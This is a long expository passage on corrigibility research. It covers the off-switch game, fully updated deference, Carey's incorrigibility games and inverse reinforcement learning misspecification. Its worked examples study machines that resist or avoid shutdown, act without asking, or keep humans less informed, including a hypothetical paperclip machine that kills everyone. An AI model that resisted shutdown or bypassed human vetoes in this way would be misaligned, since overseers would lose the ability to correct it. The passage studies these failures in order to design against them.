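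Suppose e is 2 percent. Asking is worth about 39.7, so the robot books without asking. Now suppose it could hear Alice's answer and still make its own choice. After a "no", it would put the probability that she wants the hotel at 15.5 percent. The hotel is worth 45 on average if she wants it and −5 if she doesn't. Booking is therefore still worth 0.155 × 45 − 0.845 × 5, or about 2.8, so the robot would book the hotel even though it thinks she probably doesn't want it.

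This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, which shows only that the robot won't expect to lose by hearing the answer. Deferring also means giving up the choice of whether to follow it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues didn't need this distinction, because a robot that trusts the answer completely has no reason to go against it.

Neth points out that a similar example exists for any error rate above zero, if the robot is confident enough. People mishear each other, lie about their preferences and deceive themselves. Designers could build a machine that assumes people never do these things, but it would understand people too poorly for many tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

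Neth accepts that a robot with good reason to doubt the answer is right to ignore it, if the robot's prior is reasonable. But the game was supposed to spare designers from specifying human preferences correctly, and a correct prior over those preferences may be just as hard to specify. Carey works out cases with a wrong prior in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017).

Neth's objection defeats the claim that uncertainty guarantees deference, but it does less damage to the idea that designers can make deference likely. The robot in the example ignores Alice partly because it thinks nothing worse than −10 can happen. If it also gives a 1 percent probability to a disaster worth −1,000, the value of booking at once falls to 29.6, while asking is worth about 39.1 even with a 2 percent error rate, so the robot asks. However, designers have to make sure that it takes such disasters seriously.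 Neth worries most about a machine that is confident in an irreversible action, such as a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

Neth's other objection is that a machine may choose not to learn at all. Good's theorem assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility, but designers might prefer one that pays special attention to bad outcomes, as Russell himself suggested in 2015. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory describes such agents. In one version, an agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible gain in utility, weighted by the square of the probability of doing at least that well.

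In the earlier example of the chipped bowl, throwing it out is worth 1 if it is junk and −10 if it is an heirloom, and leaving it in the cupboard is worth 0. Suppose the robot expects only a 10 percent chance that its owner will say "junk", and that this answer would be right 97 percent of the time. After hearing it, the robot would value throwing out the bowl at −10 + 0.97² × 11, or about 0.35, so it would throw it out. But before asking, it values the plan of asking and acting on the answer at about −0.05, because it gives heavy weight to the small chance of losing an heirloom. It would therefore rather not hear the answer, whereas an expected utility maximizer would ask. Here the robot leaves the bowl alone, which is harmless, but the argument that it always wants to learn fails.

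Good's theorem also requires an agent to be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so a realistic machine should have some doubt about this. Neth argues that any such doubt can make it rational to refuse free information. None of this shows how often real machines would refuse, but Neth thinks people who rely on the theorem should have to show that such failures are rare.

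### When the human and the machine see different things

Alice knows everything relevant about the hotel, but a person supervising a capable machine may know much less than the machine does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied this problem in a paper that Russell co-wrote. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant has code that is equally likely to be legacy or modern. Only the user knows the version, and only the assistant knows the type of code. Running the code has these values:

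| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, since the code is worth −1 to them on average, and a user with version 2.0 should agree. The expected value is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and asks only about modern code, the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes runs code without asking, even when the user is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

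This problem disappears if the assistant can report which code it has. The user then allows only the two combinations that work, the expected value rises to 2, and the assistant never has to act without permission. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the machine can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the machine knows, or if the machine can communicate everything it has observed. If the machine knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer.

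Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the machine defer less. Suppose there are three equally likely versions, and running the code has these values:

| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version, the assistant should always wait, and the user should approve the code only if the version is 2.0. This plan is worth 1 on average. If the user can see the whole number, the assistant should run type A code at once and ask about type B, which the user should refuse only if the version is 1.0. The code then runs in every case except the one worth −5, and the expected value rises to 4/3. The extra information makes a better plan possible, but the assistant waits less often under that plan.

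Limited communication can have the same effect. In some constructed games, adding one message to those the machine can send changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. If the human doesn't draw any conclusions from the fact that the machine has asked, more information can leave the human worse off, so the machine may have a reason to keep them less informed.

In every game where both players act optimally, the machine bypasses the human only because this raises their shared payoff. This is dangerous if the payoff leaves out something people care about, because they would then want their veto back. The researchers don't know how common such situations are in practice. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) extends this version of the game to several steps. It adds separate terms for deference and a working off switch to the machine's utility and ranks them above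 its task, so it doesn't rely on uncertainty alone.

### Learned preferences, close choices and the price of asking

The original game doesn't explain where the robot's beliefs come from. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the human first send the robot some choices, such as preferring a risotto with 6.5 units of butter to one with 3.5. The robot learns a probability distribution over the human's utility function from these choices and then decides whether to make a new recipe, do nothing or defer. The human may choose wrongly between recipes of similar value. There are four cases:

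| | Robot certain of the human's utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human always picks the better option | Deferring is as good as any alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | Depends on how uncertain the robot is and how often the human errs |

A human may be unable to rank two recipes because the difference between them is too small to notice. Deferring to that human then has a set of possible values instead of a single one, so the robot needs a rule for comparing that set with its other options. Suppose deferring is worth either 9 or 12 and acting is worth 10. Under a strict rule, the robot defers only if both values are at least 10, so it acts. Under a lenient rule, one value of at least 10 is enough, so it defers. Making the robot uncertain about human preferences doesn't determine which rule it should use, so its designers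 still have to choose one.

In 1,000 simulations by Benavoli and colleagues, each with 30 noisy choices, a robot that kept only its single best estimate of the utility function never deferred, while three robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did. The researchers conclude that designers shouldn't use learning methods that give no measure of uncertainty. The advice is sensible, but the simulation illustrates the theorem more than it tests it, because a robot that treats its estimate as certain will attribute every disagreement to human error.

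Asking also stops being worthwhile once the interruption lowers Alice's utility by more than Δ. If her answers are perfectly reliable, Δ is 8 for the first hotel robot and 0.5 for the more confident one. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a 2022 forum post, Freedman and Gleave showed that a machine can resist correction if any of three assumptions changes slightly: that asking for feedback doesn't lower utility, that the human is rational and that the game has only one round. They suggested treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

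Competition can also make waiting less worthwhile. Suppose two robots want the last room in a hotel for different owners, and each expects to lose it half the time if it stops to ask. Asking is then worth 9 instead of 18, so both book immediately, although either would have asked if it were alone. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the off-switch game to several machines. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether machines that defer individually still defer together.

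### How much do shutdown theorems prove?

Other theorems seem to show that machines will resist shutdown, but Thorstad argues that these also prove less than people think. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramár proved one such theorem about a trained machine in a situation new to it. They assume the machine is equally likely to have learned any reward function that would have made it perform perfectly in training. For every such function that favors shutdown, one can swap the reward for being off with the reward for another new state that the machine could keep returning to. If the machine gives enough weight to future rewards, this produces an equally likely function that favors staying on. With nine such states, at most about one function in ten would favor shutdown.

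Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely, because trained systems apply what they have learned to similar situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. Similarly, it might apply what it has learned about shutdown requests to a new request.

Thorstad's reply to Thornley's theorem is closer to the off-switch game, which he cites as part of a standard solution. Thornley's machine decides whether to interfere with its shutdown button before anyone asks it to stop. If a person first asks it to shut down, the request is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic, so the machine may prefer to be off. The strength of this evidence depends on the same things as in the hotel example. An explanation of the danger gives the machine more information than Alice's "no", but a machine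 that is sure nothing terrible can happen may still carry on.

The off-switch theorem and the theorems Thorstad criticizes therefore all depend on assumptions about what a machine has learned and how it interprets people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out another assumption, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already acknowledged, that the robot has no other way to get the information that the human's decision would give it. If the robot could work out from Alice's past bookings exactly how much she would like the hotel, it could book only when she would approve. It would then expect the full 18 without asking her, so it would gain nothing by letting her veto the booking.

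## What happens when the machine has learned all it can about human preferences?

A machine that is uncertain about what people want has a reason to observe them and learn, because it can then serve them better. But that uncertainty is also its reason to defer to them, so once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to obey them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) called this the problem of fully updated deference.

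### How learning weakens the reason to ask

Suppose the robot is considering an action that is worth 10 to Alice if she wants it and −20 if she doesn't, and it is 99.9 percent sure that she wants it. Acting at once is worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 20 = 9.97. If Alice never makes mistakes, asking her first is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so the robot gains only 0.02 by asking. If the robot thinks she gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 9.99 − 10.01e, which is worse than acting at once when e is above about 0.2 percent.

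The same calculation for a robot at earlier stages of learning shows how quickly the incentive shrinks:

| Probability that Alice doesn't want the action | Gain from asking if she never errs | Error rate above which the robot acts without asking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2 | 18 percent |
| 1 percent | 0.2 | 2 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.02 | 0.2 percent |

A forum post, *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, points out that the information a machine expects to gain also runs out quickly. If people's preferences are fixed, the amount to learn about them is limited. A robot that starts with three equally likely possibilities for what those preferences are can expect to gain at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits of information in total, however long it watches. The amount it expects to learn each day must therefore eventually fall toward zero.

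*The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, identifies part of the problem. It warns that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn from those sources and only then decide whether to act.

### Yudkowsky's sixth option

Yudkowsky wrote *Problem of fully updated deference* in about 2017 for Arbital, a website that explained technical subjects. Its worked example is a machine that assigns a probability of one third to each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃. No outcome is close to the best for all three. The machine believes people know which function is right and would pursue it fairly well on their own.

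Scott Alexander made the example more concrete in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). People want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The machine starts making blue paperclips and sees its programmer lunge for the off switch. It concludes that blue paperclips were wrong and now gives the other two possibilities even odds. Suppose the machine can achieve 10 by making only the right product and 0 by making only a wrong one, while people would achieve 7 without it. It has six options:

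| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Keep making blue paperclips | 0 |
| Switch to red paperclips | 5 |
| Switch to yellow staples | 5 |
| Make half of each | 5 |
| Shut down and leave the rest to people | 7 |
| Avoid shutdown, find out which product is right, then make it | 10 |

Shutting down is the best of the first five. In general, the machine prefers it to the best compromise, u, if

½U₂(u) + ½U₃(u) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

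where v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes people would reach on their own if U₂ or U₃ were right. People can be much less capable than the machine and still satisfy this condition, because they know what to make. If there were ten equally likely products left, an even split would be worth only 1, so people would only have to do better than that.

The sixth option removes this advantage. Even if finding out used up a fifth of the machine's resources, the option would be worth 8, so the machine would still avoid shutdown. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown before it learns anything more. Yudkowsky argued that it will therefore behave much like a machine with a fixed utility function, namely the one it will have when it finishes learning. It will also resist attempts to edit its prior, since a different prior would lead to a different function.

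Preventing the machine from learning which function is right would not keep it deferential. The machine had reason to accept shutdown only because people would act on the right function, and if they do, it can learn from watching them. If it can learn nothing from their behavior, it will average over the remaining possibilities and have no reason to defer.

Russell answered in Alexander's article that "keep observing" is an action, which the machine can propose and people can veto. If observing might block train tracks or use scarce resources, he said, the machine should ask first. If observing is certain to be harmless, he didn't see the problem. Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and that it will protect itself in advance because it knows this point is coming.

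Russell's answer relies on the off-switch theorem, so it works if people never make mistakes and know what the machine will do. In the table, however, continuing is worth 10 and shutdown 7, so if people switch the machine off, it must think they are making a mistake. The danger depends on whether the machine is right.

### Right, or confidently wrong

If the machine has learned people's true preferences, its resistance may be harmless. A commenter on the forum post about information gain described such a machine as "aligned but not corrigible". The machine doesn't have to learn everything. A household robot that never finds the best cleaning schedule is fine as long as it cleans fairly regularly. And if people value having the final decision for its own sake, a machine that has learned their preferences will let them have it.

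The danger comes from a machine whose prior excluded humans' true preferences. Alexander imagines one whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color. It is uncertain about the color, so it asks, and when it is told "red", it kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The answer leaves it nothing more to learn, because it was certain from the start that it should make paperclips.

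If the machine gives a probability of zero to people not wanting paperclips, protests don't help, because under Bayes' rule the probability stays at zero whatever people do. If the probability starts at one in a million, and each protest is ten times as likely when people don't want paperclips, six independent protests raise it to even odds and nine raise it to 99.9 percent.

The machine also has to interpret behavior correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot taking turns to build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human wants either two more at the side, or one at the side and one on top. The human places a block at the side. The robot assumes that someone who wanted both at the side would certainly do this, while someone who wanted one of each would do it half the time. If it initially gave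 two at the side a probability of 20 percent, the updated probability is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. It therefore puts the last block on top, which is wrong if the human wanted two at the side. Starting on top wouldn't have helped the human, because the robot would then have been sure that they wanted one of each.

If a robot initially gives the wrong shape a probability above two thirds, the human can't correct it in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot expect the human to teach. The robot can then infer that a block at the side means the other shape, because someone who wanted one of each could have made that clear by starting on top. This works if the human is rational enough and the robot initially gives the right shape any probability above zero.

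### Carey's faulty machines

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey examined what happens when a machine's reward function contains an error the machine doesn't know about. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky action's value and gives orders, from which the machine tries to infer it.

In 10 percent of games, a programmer's sign error turns 2 − 52θ into 2 + 52θ. The faulty machine values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it chooses this action whatever θ is, and no order can change its choice. In 5 percent of games the machine is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50. This lowers the average by 2.5, while the other games together add at most 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.45. The human therefore loses at least 1.05 on average.

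Carey then added a shutdown button that the human can use after the machine has chosen the risky action but before the damage occurs. Whether the human can now achieve a positive average depends on the design:

| Design | What the faulty machine does | Can the human come out ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine decides whether to obey a shutdown order | Ignores the order | No |
| Designers hard-code it to obey | Shuts down | Yes |
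| It must obey, but can avoid the button | Avoids the button | No |
| It also gets a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working machine | No, the average is 0 |
| The reward only matches what it expects from continuing, and avoiding the button has a small cost | Shuts down | Yes |
| The reward is the same, but avoiding the button brings a small gain | Avoids the button | No |

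With hard-coded obedience, the human can always order the safe action and then order a shutdown. A working machine takes the safe action, which is worth 1. A faulty one takes the risky action and gets switched off, which is worth 0, so the average is 0.9. But if the faulty machine can get around the off button, it will, because it has learned that people sometimes give mistaken orders.

The last two designs use a simple version of utility indifference, a proposal to compensate a machine for what it loses by shutting down. The result depends on a trivial detail, such as whether the machine can use the button's parts for something else. Designers could try to make the machine exactly indifferent, but its choice would then be undefined. If they let the human break every tie, the machine would have to defer whenever it could shut down, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

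Carey also found a gap in the test that Milli and colleagues proposed for detecting a bad model. In that test, a robot obeys for a while and checks how well it predicts the human's orders. Suppose the robot treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. If the human always orders the good one, the robot's predictions seem perfect and it passes the test. It then always performs the bad one, so if the good action was shutting down, it never shuts down.

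Carey chose numbers that make the human lose, so these games don't show how often real machines would fail this way. The off-switch theorem offers no protection in these games because it assumes the machine evaluates actions with the right reward function. A shutdown button is most useful when something else has already gone wrong, so Carey proposed a small shutdown module with code that people could verify. The module would override the rest of the machine, which would have no reason to remove it and a slight reason to keep it, even if the machine's prior or reward function was wrong. Carey thought researchers could probably describe such a machine within the framework of assistance games.

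Later work also separates shutdown from learning about preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no single reward function can meet five standard criteria for corrigibility in every problem in a class where the machine can switch itself off or tamper with its rewards. It therefore ranks safety above the task. The off-switch result applies only to a machine that already tries to maximize a human's utility, and nobody has a reliable way to build one, so *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to add corrigibility to any goal.

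### Is the uncertainty permanent?

Russell's main reply is that a machine will never finish learning what people want. In *AI and Uncertainty*, he writes that people "are not born with fixed reward functions". He also wrote in 2022 that experience seems to change people's preferences, so what a robot knows about Alice can go out of date. If there is a 5 percent chance that she no longer wants the action worth 10, asking her is worth 1 more than acting at once, and the robot should ask unless it thinks she errs more than 9.5 percent of the time.

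However, permanent uncertainty isn't enough to make a machine let people switch it off. As Russell points out, a machine can average over uncertainty that it can't resolve. Changing preferences do provide new evidence, but this may give the machine a reason to keep watching people rather than to let them switch it off. They also help only with preferences that the machine thinks can change. For example, the paperclip machine might keep asking people which colors they prefer without ever asking whether they want paperclips.

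As in the hotel example, a machine that can't rule out a disaster has a more lasting reason to defer to people, but this protects them only from disasters that the machine recognizes.

### What the critics wanted from corrigibility

Ivan Vendrov argued that fully updated deference is a weak objection to making machines uncertain about their objectives. In Vendrov's reading, Yudkowsky's example gives the true human utility function a probability of zero, which supporters of the approach would agree is a mistake. If the machine gives the true function some probability, it resists shutdown only because it believes shutdown would be worse for people. That belief may be correct, and more capable machines should be wrong less often. Vendrov thought the real problems were bad priors and competition, which may lead developers to favor machines that act effectively over machines with accurate beliefs.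 Vendrov didn't claim the approach would succeed, and thought reasoning with a wide enough prior might be intractable.

Paul Christiano replied that the critics were worried about the case Vendrov had set aside. Many of them doubt that anyone can write a procedure that would learn the right values, even from unlimited data. They want corrigibility as insurance, so that people can still correct a machine that learns the wrong values. Fully updated deference shows that uncertainty doesn't provide this insurance. Greater capability doesn't provide it either, because the paperclip machine could be right about every fact, including that people don't want paperclips, and still make them.

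Christiano thought people could still be optimistic if machines are a long way from learning all they can. According to Christiano, Russell hoped that cognitive science would keep up with AI, so that people would always have a good enough prior for the machines of the time. Christiano found this plausible mainly as a stopgap. Vendrov largely agreed, and added that a stopgap would be valuable because it would give people more time.

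Russell and Yudkowsky both responded to Alexander's argument that learning preferences doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to get the rules for learning right. Russell compared the task to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number. Nobody can do that in their head, but writing a correct algorithm for it is real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he denied that this helps with shutdown, because a machine with a flawed rule wouldn't let people use its off switch, and the switch would be unnecessary if the rule were perfect.

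Russell also argued that a prior could exclude the true utility function and still be good enough. For example, it might include one that is 0.1 percent different, meaning that a machine maximizing it would give people at least 99.9 percent of the best possible result. They would probably still be far better off than without the machine. Yudkowsky expected that any rule people currently know how to write would end up much further from human values.

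Russell's conclusion follows because he measures the difference by its results. But functions with similar formulas can have very different results, as with the machine that maximized x + 0.99y and left people with nothing. His reply therefore doesn't show that a small mistake in writing the prior would be harmless. Alexander didn't pick a winner but said the crux was whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Carey's games show that it could, at least if the designers make a certain kind of error.

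### What a wide prior can repair

Not every machine becomes dangerous once it has finished learning, but Christiano's version of the objection still holds. Uncertainty doesn't protect people from errors in the things a machine isn't uncertain about. It is also hard to tell from the outside whether a machine is resisting because it is right or because it is confidently wrong.

A wide prior helps with preferences that the designers would otherwise have left out. If the prior gives the true utility function some probability and people's behavior favors it, the machine can eventually find it. But Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot had the right shape in its prior and still built the wrong one, because it misread the human's move. A wider prior over θ wouldn't have fixed Carey's sign error, and no amount of evidence about preferences would help a machine that can't tell shutting down from carrying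 on. A wide prior also doesn't help if several utility functions predict the same behavior.

Designers could try to include these errors in the prior too, but they would have to think of them first. Yudkowsky suggested that a full solution might need a machine that believes its conclusions about its objective will be wrong even after it has allowed for that possibility. He compared this to a decision theory puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that whichever of two cities he chooses will be the wrong one. Arbital presents this idea as a direction for research. Until someone turns it into a design, a machine with a wide prior still needs a shutdown mechanism that works when the prior is wrong.

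## Can human behavior tell a machine what people want?

Russell's third principle has machines learn about people's preferences from their behavior, so misreadings like the one by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building robot are a problem for it. Russell gives the example of a chess player whose mistake leads to a forced loss. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational might well infer that the player preferred to lose.

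He writes that the machine must take into account how people actually think to avoid this conclusion. But it is unclear how accurate its model of human thinking has to be, or whether it could learn such a model by watching people.

### How much noise to assume

The usual remedy is to assume that people choose noisily. In the Boltzmann model, a person takes action a with probability

P(a) = exp(β · Q(a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′))

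Here Q(a) is the value of the action to the person, including its later consequences, and the sum runs over all the available actions. With β = 0 the person chooses at random, and with a large β the person almost always picks the best action. (In the off-switch game, a larger β meant more noise.)

Suppose the chess player has two moves, one that keeps the game going and one that loses. The moves are worth 1 and 0 to a player who wants to win, and 0 and 1 to a player who wants to lose. The machine starts out 99 percent sure that the player wants to win, and then sees the losing move:

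| Assumed β | Chance that a player who wants to win makes the losing move | Machine's new probability that the player wants to lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 percent | 3 percent |
| 2 | 12 percent | 7 percent |
| 5 | 0.7 percent | 60 percent |
| 10 | 0.005 percent | 99.6 percent |

The same move can support either conclusion, depending on the value of β that the designers chose. They could estimate β from many earlier choices, but the model assumes that each mistake is independent of the last. A player who has never learned to spot a certain trap will fall into it every time. After three such losses, a machine with β = 2 would assign an 80 percent probability to the player wanting to lose.

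Economists use the same formula and call it the logit model, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their version the person makes no mistakes, and choices only look random because they also depend on something the observer can't see, such as the person's mood. The difference matters because a robot meant to help should correct a mistake but respect a hidden reason, and the formula fits both.

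The method can still be useful where people understand their choices well. Rawat and Rust describe a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

### Why any preference fits any behavior

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a machine can't separate people's preferences from their irrationality by observing behavior unless it assumes something about at least one of them. The paper describes a person by a reward function R and a "planner" p, which covers everything that leads from preferences to behavior, including biases. The observed behavior is p(R), and many pairs of p and R produce the same behavior.

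Suppose the dinner robot's owner burns the toast every morning. The robot could explain this in at least four ways:

- The owner wants golden toast but gets distracted.
- The owner wants nothing and follows a routine.
- The owner wants to do exactly what they are doing at each moment, and succeeds perfectly.
- The owner wants the opposite of that, and always picks the worst action available.

Observing more mornings wouldn't help, because all four explanations can predict the person's behavior on every one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine can predict the person's behavior perfectly. Even then, whatever the machine does, there is a reward function under which it loses at least half as much as it would in the worst possible case.

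Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The last three explanations of the toast need little more than a description of what the owner does. The sensible one also has to describe the owner's preferences and biases, which takes more information. For example, people will pay more or less for goods depending on irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of someone's preferences would have to include how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

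Choosing the simplest explanation also can't distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposite. If a planner and a reward function explain the behavior, so does the reversed planner with the reversed reward function, and the program for the reversed pair needs only two extra minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture that sensible explanations are more complicated with informal arguments. The result about reversed preferences is firmer, although it depends on using a reasonable programming language. They conclude that machines need "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply them. People judge each other's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

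The third principle is therefore incomplete. Asking the owner about the toast doesn't avoid the problem, because the answer is also behavior, and the robot has to make the mild assumption that people usually mean what they say. The theorem rules out a machine that assumes nothing about human rationality, but Russell doesn't propose one.

Designers can also supply the missing assumptions through examples. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a system on behavior from tasks whose rewards are known, so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behavior. The assumptions then come from the reward labels, and the method depends on people making similar mistakes in new tasks.

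### How accurate does the model have to be?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines what happens when people don't behave as the machine's model predicts. It assumes the machine has enough observations to determine how often a person takes each action in each situation. Under that assumption, a machine that models people as choosing perfectly has no guarantee of inferring the right preferences if they differ from its model in any way.

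The Boltzmann model is much more robust. It still identifies the best behavior if the person takes every action some of the time and the best ones most often. If only β is wrong, it also correctly ranks all other ways of behaving. This is consistent with the chess example, because the machine there had seen only one move. Over many games, the machine could infer under any positive β that a player wants to win if the player usually makes the better move, but not if the player always falls into the same trap.

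Other errors are more serious. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied a machine that is slightly wrong about the discount factor, which sets how much less people care about later rewards. Suppose the machine assumes a factor of 0.91. Its estimate of the person's reward function could include a gain of 910 points for entering a shop and a loss of 1,000 for leaving one step later. At the moment of entry, the loss counts as 0.91 × 1,000 = 910, so the two cancel. The machine therefore predicts the same behavior with or without them, and whether they belong in the reward function can't be determined from behavior.

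If the person's real discount factor is 0.90, the loss counts as only 900, so each visit seems worth 10 points. If dinner is worth 1, a machine that later plans with the correct factor will keep going back to the shop.

Skalse and Abate measured such errors on a scale from 0, where two reward functions rank all ways of behaving identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. They proved that however close the assumed discount factor is to the real one, the error can reach 0.5, where the two functions have almost nothing in common. The same is true if the machine is slightly wrong about how actions affect the world. The discounting result matters in practice because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

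These are worst cases, and a machine biased toward simple reward functions might never add the points for the shop. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also proved that tiny differences between actual and predicted behavior can produce large errors. But they note that their proof relies on reward functions very close to zero, which people are unlikely to have. They also cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, in which a wrong model of human behavior led to large errors but a better model reduced them. Improving these models is therefore worthwhile, though no theorem guarantees that a nearly correct one is good enough.

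Watching people in different surroundings can remove some of the ambiguity. A driver who takes a short, flat road might care about distance or hills, and watching the same driver in a town where the flat road is longer would reveal which. Earlier researchers showed that as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses where to ask for the next demonstration. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with. Their main guarantees assume that the person's behavior follows the assumed noise model and that the machine knows the amount of noise. If the behavior doesn't follow the model, the machine's possible error grows as the behavior gets further from optimal.

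Some biases cannot be detected from a person's choices, however long a machine watches. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who learns by trial which of several options is best, while a machine sees only the user's choices. Suppose a restaurant is good on 60 percent of nights, but the user remembers a quarter of the bad meals as good. The user then remembers 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 percent of the meals as good. If the same bias affects every restaurant, the user chooses exactly like an unbiased person in a town with better restaurants, and the machine cannot tell which of the two it is watching.

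The machine may be able to detect confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. Biechy and colleagues proved that the machine can test for this bias if the user is confident enough in an option. When the machine makes that option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will almost certainly give it up, and a biased one almost certainly won't. But the machine has to give the user bad experiences on purpose, and the test can fail for biases that don't depend on what the user believes.

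### Which year's self should the machine serve?

Since people's preferences seem to change, Russell asks whether a machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035 or some average over time.

A machine may also be able to change people's preferences. Suppose the dinner robot's owner values a good curry at 9, a failed one at 0 and porridge at 3. The robot's curries succeed half the time, so they are worth 4.5 on average. If it served only porridge for a month, the owner would come to value porridge at 8. A robot that satisfies whatever preferences its owner has at the time would do this, because the gains afterwards would make up for the month's losses in about two weeks. Averaging the owner's values from before and after the change doesn't prevent it, because porridge is then worth 5.5, still more than curry.

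A robot that served only the owner's present preferences would stick to curry, and it might also discourage the owner from doing anything that would change their tastes, such as traveling or taking a cooking class. This rule is even less suitable for children. Russell points out that newborns lack the rich preferences of adults, so somebody has to influence what they come to want. He suggests that people acquire preferences partly through something like inverse reinforcement learning, by adopting those that would explain the behavior of people around them. Culture and propaganda also shape preferences in ways that suit the powerful. A machine can't just protect the preferences people would have had without outside influence, because there may be no such preferences.

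Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that manipulation could be defined as a machine pushing people into situations where they serve their own preferences badly. This definition would cover a website that exploits impulsive buyers, but the machine would have to know people's preferences to apply it. It also doesn't clearly cover the porridge robot, whose owner ends up eating porridge and liking it.

Behavior can also change when preferences don't. Someone who stops ordering curry may have lost the taste for it or learned that this restaurant makes it badly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning, and notes that earlier attempts to model people who are uncertain or choose suboptimally assumed their behavior was fixed.

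### Serving several people

A machine that serves several people also has to decide how to weigh their preferences. Russell refers readers to a theorem on this that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences and the group's satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions.

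For example, if one dinner is worth 9 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and another is worth 4 to each, an equally weighted sum favors the first by 10 to 8. A rule based only on the worse-off person's value favors the second, but this rule violates one of Harsanyi's conditions once gambles are involved. The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and a plain sum includes a cruel person's pleasure in someone else's suffering. Russell lists the preferences of evil people as an open problem, along with goods that people value partly because others don't have them.

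The noise in people's choices makes the weights harder to set. Suppose Alice picks tea over coffee 73 percent of the time and Bob picks coffee over tea 73 percent of the time. In the Boltzmann model, β times the difference in value is then about 1 for each of them. If the robot uses β = 1 for both, their inferred preferences are equally strong. If it uses β = 0.1 for Bob, treating him as a noisier chooser, his inferred preference is ten times as strong as hers and the robot favors coffee. An error in β that wouldn't change the ranking of one person's options can therefore change whose preference the robot satisfies.

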